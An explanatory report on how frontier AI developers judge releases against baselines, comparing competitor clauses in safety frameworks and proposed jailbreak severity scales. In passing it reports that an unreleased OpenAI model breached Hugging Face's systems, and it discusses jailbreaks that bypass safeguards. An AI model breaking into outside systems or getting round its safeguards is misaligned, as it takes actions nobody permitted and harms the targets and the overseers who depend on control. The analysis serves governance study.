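# Judging each new AI model only against the models already released

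## What it means to compare a new model with a baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a new AI model adds to the risk that existed without it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their day, use the idea when deciding whether to release a model and how heavily to protect it. They are concerned with severe harms, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, an attack on the software that runs a power grid, or an AI system acting against its developer's intentions. A company that judges a release by marginal risk asks how much more likely or severe the release would make these harms. To answer, it has to choose a point of comparison, called the baseline.

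Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, contrast marginal risk with absolute risk, which is the total amount of risk with nothing subtracted. The relation between the two is a subtraction:

*marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk at the baseline*

The first term on the right is the absolute risk, which depends on the state of the world after the release, including the new model, older models, search engines, textbooks, and the number of people who want to do harm. The second term depends on the choice of baseline, so two companies can agree on every fact about a model and still report different marginal risks for it.

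Marginal risk is appealing partly because the absolute probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence to base an estimate on. Williams and colleagues point out that a comparison between two situations can still be meaningful when nobody knows the absolute probability in either.

### Where the comparison enters a release decision

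Developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess severe risks and decide on protections and release. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) dates the first frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. The Forum is an industry body whose members include both companies, along with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had a framework. The documents differ a good deal. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks and most other developers do not.

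Most frameworks work in two steps. The developer first tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. Meta gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of such an ability, in a scenario where it could help someone develop a biological weapon. If the tests show that the model has reached the threshold, the developer then asks whether its safeguards, the measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, bring the remaining risk low enough for release. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, limit who gets access, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Older safety disciplines call the risk before such measures inherent risk and the risk after them residual risk.

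A developer can use a baseline at either step. The developer may define the threshold as a comparison, so that a model crosses the threshold only by letting people do what existing tools would not. Or it may make the comparison later, when judging how much its own safeguards still achieve given what other companies have already released. The Frontier Model Forum also uses the comparison to help decide which dangers belong in a framework, listing heightened marginal risk as one feature of such dangers. This means that the model has to be more than a similarly effective alternative to a search engine.

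A capability threshold is already an indirect measure of risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safety engineers traditionally describe risk by the severity and likelihood of a harm, and that aviation and nuclear regulators set limits as probabilities of accident or death. AI developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk. Their thresholds describe what a model could help someone do, but not how often anyone would do it.

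### From uplift to risk

For misuse, the usual measure is uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) mostly avoids the term, on the grounds that it presumes an improvement the evidence does not always support and that different research communities use it for different questions.

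To measure uplift, researchers can recruit people without special training and randomly assign them to two groups. One group does the task with the model, and the control group does it with something else, called the baseline. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet search, sometimes implicitly. The same document suggests that comparing it with other available language models could be valuable when the aim is to assess a particular release. The experiment would be almost the same, but if last year's chatbot helps at all with the task, giving it to the control group will shrink the measured uplift even though the new model is just as capable.

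A success rate is not yet a risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might get from one to the other:

1. The developer estimates the existing level of risk, supposing that it does not deploy its AI assistant. For this it needs to know how much time a harmful project would cost a novice, and how many novices would be willing to spend that much.
2. It estimates the risk if it deployed the assistant without safeguards.
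3. It works out how far the safeguards lower that risk, using the results of tests on them. This gives a new curve of time costs, which it combines with the same estimate of people's willingness to pay them.
4. It subtracts the first figure from the last.

The result could be expressed in expected deaths per year or in money. Including time and willingness matters because a model can raise risk in two ways: by making each attempt more likely to succeed, and by making the project take so much less time or money that more people try. A trial with volunteers measures only the first.

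The baseline in that procedure is a world without this one assistant, which can still include every other model already on the market. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead uses the risk when nobody uses language models at all, estimated from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement. Both approaches subtract the baseline risk from the risk with the model. For scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, there is no earlier, AI-free version of the harm to estimate. If the baseline risk is zero, marginal risk equals absolute risk. The two differ for this kind of danger only when the baseline includes other AI systems.

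### Four baselines, and a simpler division

Williams and colleagues describe four baselines that turn up in discussions of frontier AI.

The first baseline is human performance. Testers give a model and a group of people the same tasks and compare the results. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that these comparisons need more rigour and transparency than they usually get. A careful comparison can show that a model troubleshoots a laboratory procedure as well as a trained biologist does, but it can't show how many more attacks would succeed as a result without an account of who would use the model and for what.

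A developer can instead compare a new model with the world at an earlier date, such as with the models available in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a static historical standard because the developer sets it once and never adjusts it. Everyone can then use the same point of comparison from year to year. The Forum objects that the threat landscape changes over time, in some cases for reasons unrelated to AI, so a 2023 baseline reflects present conditions less accurately each year.

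The third possible baseline is the developer's own previous model. Williams and colleagues cite one evaluation of this type. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the evaluation in November 2024. This comparison is the easiest to carry out when the developer does it, because it has full access to both models.

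The last possible baseline is a competitor's model. To use it, the developer needs to know how capable that model is and how well the competitor has protected it, but may have little information beyond public statements. Several companies nonetheless refer to this comparison in their frameworks, some more explicitly than others.

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, propose a simpler division between a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline, which includes the already available models that enable the most risk. They reviewed developers' frameworks and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they meant.

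"Pre-AI" is a slightly loose name, since Chen and Alaga's own example is a world with only 2023-level technology, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year. The advantage of such a baseline is that it is fixed, meaning that it does not change when new models appear. A baseline of search engines alone, or of the tools available in 2021, would also be fixed. A moving baseline includes the newest models already released, so each more capable release raises it. A rule that always compares a new model with the developer's latest model, or with a competitor's best available model, uses a moving baseline. Human performance is harder to classify, but it counts as fixed as long as the people in the comparison work without AI tools.

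The literature does not use "marginal risk" consistently. This report follows Williams and colleagues, who use the term for a comparison with any baseline, fixed or moving. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts marginal assessments with static standards, so only a comparison with a moving baseline counts as marginal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the increase beyond the risk that existing models or other technologies already pose, so its baseline also includes existing models. A statement that a model adds little marginal risk can therefore mean little risk beyond a fixed baseline or little beyond what existing models already pose, depending on who makes it.

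Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them after release. The model therefore remains part of every later baseline that counts the tools people can actually obtain. By contrast, a company can withdraw a chatbot that it runs on its own servers, which lowers that baseline. Comparisons with a baseline come up most often in debates over open-weight releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also concedes that most current evaluations do not systematically measure models against such baselines.

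### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a developer has tested how often novices succeed at a dangerous task with help from its new model. The numbers here are invented. With the new model, 25% succeed. The figure was 22% with the previous frontier model, 12% with the best model of 2023, and 10% with search engines alone. Suppose also that the developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards whenever a model adds five percentage points or more to the success rate.

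| Baseline | Success at the baseline | Success with the new model | Added by the new model | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous frontier model | 22% | 25% | 3 points | No |
| Best model of 2023 | 12% | 25% | 13 points | Yes |
| Search engines alone | 10% | 25% | 15 points | Yes |

The model and the quality of the developer's tests are the same in every row, and one novice in four succeeds with the model each time. The model passes in the first row and fails in the other two only because of the baseline the developer subtracted.

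The differences are in percentage points because these express an increase in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) advises stating increases in risk this way rather than in relative terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. (An absolute increase is different from "absolute risk" in the sense of total risk.) In the example, going from 22% to 25% is a relative increase of about 14%, and going from 10% to 25% is a relative increase of 150%. Readers can't tell from either relative figure how many people succeed unless they also know the starting level. An increase of three percentage points means three more successes per hundred attempts, whatever the baseline, although the total number of successes would rise by more than that if the better tool also led more people to try.

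None of the three answers is wrong. The 15 points measure how much more a novice can do with the new model than with a search engine. The 3 points come closer to measuring what this release changes, if the people who would misuse the new model already have the previous one and would otherwise use it. Koessler and colleagues found it unclear, for many AI risks, whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own or only its competitors'.

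For a single release, a developer could report all three figures and let readers judge. But a release rule needs a single baseline, and the developer has to apply the rule again to the next model. If the baseline is search engines or the models of 2023, the developer would subtract the same 10% or 12% next time. If it is the latest release, the developer would subtract 25%, the result of the model that just passed. What happens to the total risk when the baseline is always the latest release?

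## How release rules use existing models as the yardstick

A developer's release rules may compare a new model with the developer's own earlier one, usually to decide how much new testing and protection the new model needs. The rules may also compare it with other companies' models, and some developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards when a competitor's are weaker.

### A developer's own earlier model

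Many of the models AI companies release are variations on models they have already tested. They train an existing model further on new material (fine-tuning), train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), or store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to make it cheaper to run (quantization). Testing every variant from scratch would be slow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company is releasing better models more often than ever and needs evaluations that can keep up.

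This second version of the framework, dated April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In each area OpenAI sets a High threshold, for abilities that would significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that would open an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release outside the company and compares the results with cutoffs it has set in advance. If a model stays below the cutoffs, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, can conclude that the model has reached neither threshold and recommend no further action.

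OpenAI starts from the original model's result when it assesses variants. It requires this testing for incremental updates and distilled models only if their capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly significant amount. According to a footnote, if OpenAI has found that a model does not cross a High threshold, models it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from that one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

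A compressed copy is unlikely to know more virology than the original, so the rule seems reasonable for quantization. It is less clearly reasonable for fine-tuning, because further training can give a model new skills. The exception for significant increases is meant for such cases, but it works only if OpenAI sees some sign of an increase before it runs the tests best suited to finding one.

The earlier result may also understate what the model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since people keep finding better prompts, tools and software for drawing out a model's abilities. A model that stayed below the High threshold in January might reach it in December with better tools, and so might a variant of it. Equal scores for the two models on January's tests would not rule this out.

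A model can need a new assessment even if it is only as capable as one already released. OpenAI lists significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, as reasons to apply the framework again when the old reports no longer fit. These changes don't make the model itself more capable, but they let people do more with it and reduce OpenAI's control over how they use it.

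Earlier releases also affect the work on safeguards. When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report describing how harm could come about, the protections against each route to harm and how well these work. OpenAI expects to reuse many protections, so most releases may need few new ones and little additional stress-testing. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents can screen two similar models equally well, but if users have learned to get round it on the old model, the new model has the same weakness.

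### "Similarly safe or safer" in the European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also includes a comparison of this kind. The Code covers how developers assess and reduce what EU law calls systemic risks. Companies that follow it document their assessment of each covered model in a Safety and Security Model Report, and an appendix has provisions for models that count as "similarly safe or safer".

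OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI, shows one use of this status. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of these circumstances:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
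- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's appendix.

This exemption applies to the periodic update of a report and does not by itself permit a release. Separately, OpenAI must reassess the risks and update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The company also says it may run lighter tests between full assessments, for instance when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the model needs more protection or the report needs revising.

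OpenAI exempts unchanged models, measuring change from the last update of the report rather than from the last release. The difference matters when a company makes many small improvements.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer fully assesses a model with which 10% of novices succeed at a dangerous task. The developer then releases four updates, each of which raises that figure by three percentage points. Its rule requires a new full assessment when the success rate has risen by five points or more.

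| Model | Novices who succeed | Rise since the last release | Rise since the last full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fully assessed | 10% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Update 2 | 16% | 3 points | 6 points: new full assessment |
| Update 3 | 19% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Update 4 | 22% | 3 points | 6 points: new full assessment |

If the developer compares each update with the last release, it never repeats the full assessment, even though the success rate more than doubles. If it compares each update with the last model it fully assessed, it has to repeat the assessment for the second and fourth updates. The staff assessing the fourth update then have to consider a model that helps 22% of novices, rather than a three-point improvement.

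Measuring from the last full assessment does not limit the total change, since the developer could find 16% acceptable and later find 22% acceptable. But it would have to make that judgement openly within the company, with new evidence, and the unexamined change would always stay below five points, apart from errors in the lighter tests. Those errors could be large. A developer using a lighter test that cannot detect a three-point difference will honestly report "no material change" after every update in the table.

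OpenAI's footnote on variants defines the reference less precisely, as a model that the company has already determined did not cross any High threshold. It does not settle whether a variant covered by that finding, without a full set of tests of its own, can serve as the reference for the next variant. If it can, the company could release a long series of small modifications based on tests of the first model. In ambiguous cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

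### OpenAI's competitor clause

Comparisons with competitors can have larger consequences than comparisons with a developer's own earlier model. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to such comparisons: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of the six have a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones.

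OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause. The 2025 version has one, in a section with the title "Marginal risk". It concerns the possibility that another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does not protect it in a way comparable to OpenAI's own commitments. OpenAI reasons that this could significantly raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could still achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

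- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." If every company kept this promise, none could use the clause to become less protective than the competitor it was responding to. But the promise does not set any particular level of protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon and a competitor's stopped 60%, OpenAI could lower its figure to 61% and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and the framework gives no number for a meaningful increase. OpenAI would also be measuring the increase from a total that the competitor's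 release had already raised.

The clause covers both High and Critical capability. When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's normal rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The clause therefore allows some relaxation even where the framework is strictest, if a competitor has reached that threshold with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's capabilities, the threats, the strength of the safeguards, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate this baseline, OpenAI reviews other companies' models that have crossed its thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. This is part of the ordinary review of every model above a threshold, and the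 three conditions do not apply to it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major release decisions and information about the safeguards on models above the High threshold, with redactions where necessary. Outsiders may or may not be able to tell from this how much weight the group gave to other companies' models.

Both uses of the comparison require OpenAI to assess a competitor's model and its safeguards, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can assess either reliably. Developers already struggle to measure their own models' dangerous abilities, and what a competitor publishes may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. A company that believes exaggerated claims could lower its safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

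The competitor's safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. Companies keep some of them secret, sometimes for good security reasons, and a tester who sees only a model's answers can't observe everything done before its release. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different methods. If an assessor misses some of the competitor's protections, the case for lowering one's own will look stronger than it is.

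Outside testing can fill part of this gap. Williams and colleagues mention that companies have sometimes worked together on evaluations. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI launched a public ranking, which it describes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to get each one to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A common measure would make it easier to check a company's promise to stay "more protective" than a competitor, at least on how well its models resist this kind of misuse. It would not show how quickly a company notices a dangerous user and closes the account.

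### The other developers' comparisons

Google DeepMind's wording has changed twice. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' protections. Under the second, from February 2025, the company's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that provision in September 2025 but kept a narrower one on security, meaning the protection of a model's weights against theft. The company may adjust the recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

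The reasoning is clearest when the public model is open-weight, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one can be downloaded for free. It is weaker when people can use the public model but not download it, because the owner can still watch for misuse and cut off access, which nobody can do with a stolen copy. Google DeepMind also says that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This supports common standards, but a company could equally use it to justify not acting alone.

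Meta built the comparison into its definition of a dangerous model. Its February 2025 framework bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. A model meets the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

Read literally, this test doesn't count a model as uniquely enabling if another available model has the same dangerous ability. Suppose that models A and B are both available and that each can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The scenario could still occur if either model were removed, so neither is uniquely enabling, even though removing both would make the scenario impossible. The test is therefore stricter for the first company to reach a dangerous ability than for every company after it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition, and Meta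 may well read it less literally.

OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its criteria on which dangers to track, but it uses a different baseline. One of its criteria is that a harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about in the same way with existing tools and without frontier AI. This baseline excludes all frontier AI, not just one model. In the example of A and B, the harm would still count as net new no matter how many companies offered a model that made it possible.

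Microsoft and Amazon use the comparison to judge how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. After testing a model, Microsoft makes what it calls a holistic assessment, which considers the marginal uplift the model may provide over "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. This baseline moves as new tools and information become available. Amazon's thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks refer to material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Amazon's baseline could include other companies' chatbots, since they are existing tools, but internet search is the only example it gives.

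| Developer | Baseline | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A competitor's High or Critical system with weaker safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires in that area |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Publicly available models with weaker security | The recommended protection of a model's weights |
| Meta (February 2025) | The world without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
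| Microsoft (February 2025) | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a tracked capability, and at what level |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches the threshold |

One company's release can change another company's comparison. Meta considers benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release a model below its critical threshold, and Williams and colleagues think this may incline Meta to release models with lighter safeguards. Once Meta has published a model's weights, Microsoft's baseline includes that model. Microsoft could then find that its own next model adds less to what is already available, even though neither company has broken a rule.

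According to Williams and colleagues, Europe's Code of Practice appears to permit comparison with open models when a company decides how securely to guard its model weights. They found it less clear whether a company may also use comparisons with competitors to justify weaker measures against misuse or against a model acting outside human control.

Williams and colleagues give no example of a company having lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause. OpenAI has promised to publicly acknowledge any such change, but the passages they quote from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon contain no similar promise. Meta and Amazon might also have nothing to announce, because their thresholds are themselves comparisons. A competitor's release can keep a model below such a threshold, leaving the developer with no stronger safeguards to waive.

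### OpenAI's changes in 2026

The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce the risk sufficiently. It contains no competitor clause, but it did not cancel the 2025 clause. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The two documents are meant to work together.

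Some of the risk tiers in the new document also rely on comparisons. A model in the second tier for biological and chemical weapons gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021, a baseline carried over from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's lowest tier for cyberattacks covers models whose assistance is equivalent to "publicly available resources", with no date given, so more assistance could fit that description as more capable cyber tools become public. The higher cyber tiers depend on specific abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, regardless of what other models can do.

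In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. The announcement was mainly about monitoring, security and alignment during development, so it gives little indication of what will happen to the competitor clause.

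OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage between training and public release. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. They could answer this by looking only at the model and its surroundings, or they could also count competitors' models as part of the background risk, as the Safety Advisory Group does under the 2025 framework.

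### Rating jailbreaks against what attackers already have

Rules for dealing with failures after a release have also begun to use a moving baseline. Developers receive many reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and need to decide which reports are serious. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. In November the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, published a similar draft.

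Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak on four measures: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone can find it. If the first measure, capability gain, is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak goes into the lowest category, "informational". Otherwise, the combined score gives a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower.

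Anthropic illustrates the baseline by imagining someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability, at different dates. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the vulnerability. Today the vulnerability is well known and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability. Anthropic points out that the model does the same thing each time, and the rating changes because the baseline has changed.

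The same comparison helps determine what the company's safeguards block. Anthropic wants the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find. If many of those models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable find and fix it, since defenders then gain more than attackers. So as competitors' models improve, Anthropic wants to block fewer kinds of requests.

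The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework uses four similar scores from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum hopes companies will use it as a common standard, but is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Capability gain again matters most and limits the effect of the other scores. It is zero when a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing models or tools provide. This baseline shifts as models improve, so a zero in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a zero in 2028.

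The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain can still be harmful, and that the developer should deal with it through its usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings. For example, a jailbreak might get a model to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. An attacker can already buy this service on the black market or use a less protected model, so the jailbreak scores zero unless it makes a better attack possible.

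The website example scores zero for a different reason than the Log4Shell example. Log4Shell became less useful to attackers partly because defenders could use the same public knowledge to detect it. The website attack may be as damaging as ever, but it scores zero because it is available elsewhere. A score based only on what attackers gain over existing tools treats the two cases alike, although the danger has fallen in one and may have risen in the other.

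The top of the Forum's scale uses yet another comparison. A jailbreak scores three for capability gain if the model can then carry out cyberattacks about as well as it would with no safeguards at all. The two ends of the scale are consistent while the model is far ahead of other tools. If other tools catch up, a jailbreak could remove all of the model's protection, which would score three, and still give attackers nothing they did not already have, which would score zero.

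## The case for judging a release by the risk it adds

A company deciding whether to release a model can affect only what happens afterwards. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious cyberattacks next year without the model and 101 with it. Withholding the model would prevent one attack. If the company cited all 101 attacks as its reason for refusing, it would be blaming the release for 100 that would happen anyway. People who defend basing release decisions on marginal risk start from this argument. They add that a careful company may do harm by stopping while its competitors continue, and that it is unfair to block one model for giving help that other models already give.

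### What a release changes

The idea became prominent in AI policy through the debate over open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes an early policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others, who urged readers to compare the risk of open models with that of closed models or older technologies. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this advice into a method. At the time, the US Department of Commerce was preparing a report for the President on the benefits and risks of open models.

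Kapoor and colleagues thought that researchers disagreed about these risks partly because they were answering different questions. Some had found that a language model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that anyone could find the same information on the internet. Both statements can be true, and neither settles how much the model helps an attacker. The method has six steps:

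1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new tools.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

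Judging a release by the risk it adds requires more than an uplift trial, because the assessor has to consider defences as well as abilities. A model might write excellent phishing emails and still add little risk if email filters catch them as often as those written by people.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger to society, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

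Kapoor and colleagues then tried the method on two kinds of misuse and got different results. Open models seemed to add little risk to software security, because attackers had long used automated tools to find flaws, and defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they concluded that open models added considerable risk and that plausible defences looked difficult. Photoshop and face-swapping programs had existed for years, but users could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share that model with people who had no expertise. Many of these models could run on a phone, and users could easily get round their safeguards.

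The 2024 conclusion about software flaws rested on the openly stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so nobody should rely on that conclusion without repeating the analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their method was not a complete basis for release decisions. It gives no way to weigh added risks against added benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't make developers and online platforms cooperate, even where it shows that they need to.

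A developer that counts only the risk its model adds must also count only the benefit it adds, which can weaken the case for release. If people can already get equally good medical advice from three chatbots, a fourth adds little benefit, for the same reason that it may add little risk. The fourth could still be cheaper, or push other developers to improve theirs, but its developer would have to show this.

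Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with older technology, closed models or any other relevant reference point. But the argument for judging a release by what the decision changes works only if the baseline moves as new models are released.

### When a careful company stops and others continue

Holding a model back can have drawbacks beyond the lost benefits. Customers may go to a company with weaker safeguards, and the company that held back may lose its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic has changed its policy more than once because of this concern.

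Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of what the company calls if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2026), which tied capability thresholds to stricter safeguards. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready.

Even this version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions. Williams and Freund (2026) quote the provision in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The example given was a situation where a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

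In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception into a competitor clause, dropping the requirements that the other developer be a bad actor and that catastrophe be imminent. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that in that case it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

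With Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company reversed the arrangement. It stopped promising to bring the absolute risk of its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. As its reason it gave a collective-action problem, meaning a situation in which people could solve a problem together but no one can solve it alone:

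1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on every developer.
2. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards, others may carry on with weak ones.
3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe.

Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

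Anthropic had practical reasons too. Its announcement explained that its tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. This made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to the research organisation RAND, nobody can currently achieve the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and companies would probably need government help to do so.

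Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity. He thinks the old policy gave staff a reason to argue that models were below the thresholds, because admitting otherwise could force the company into years of delay. He also expects that pausing alone in the present political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit.

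Withdrawing a careful company's model can increase successful misuse. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a chatbot. Two would succeed if all of them used the careful company's model, ten if they used a careless competitor's, and one if they used only search engines. If the careful company withdraws its model, some of the 100 switch to the competitor's and the rest use search engines. At these rates, more than two people would be expected to succeed if at least 12 switch to the competitor's model.

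| Success with the careful company's model | Number who must switch for withdrawal to raise the total |
|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | More than 11 of the 100 |
| 5 in 100 | More than 44 of the 100 |
| 8 in 100 | More than 77 of the 100 |

In the first row, withdrawal is harmful even if only a small share of users switch. In the last, it helps unless more than three-quarters of them do. The argument for staying in the market is therefore strongest for a company that is much safer than whoever would replace it, and it weakens with each safeguard the company gives up. A company can't use the argument to justify lowering its safeguards to about its competitor's level, because little safety would then be lost if it left the market.

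The calculation leaves out the effect on the pace of development. A careful company that stays in the race may do useful safety research, but it also gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Every developer can also tell itself that it is the careful one. If they all do, each has a reason to continue, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

Karnofsky doubts that this is the situation today. He believes some companies close behind the frontier would use a competitor's pause to catch up. If he is right, an offer to slow down together would fail for now, but it could still be worth making.

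### What Anthropic still promises

The latest version found here of these rules is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July.

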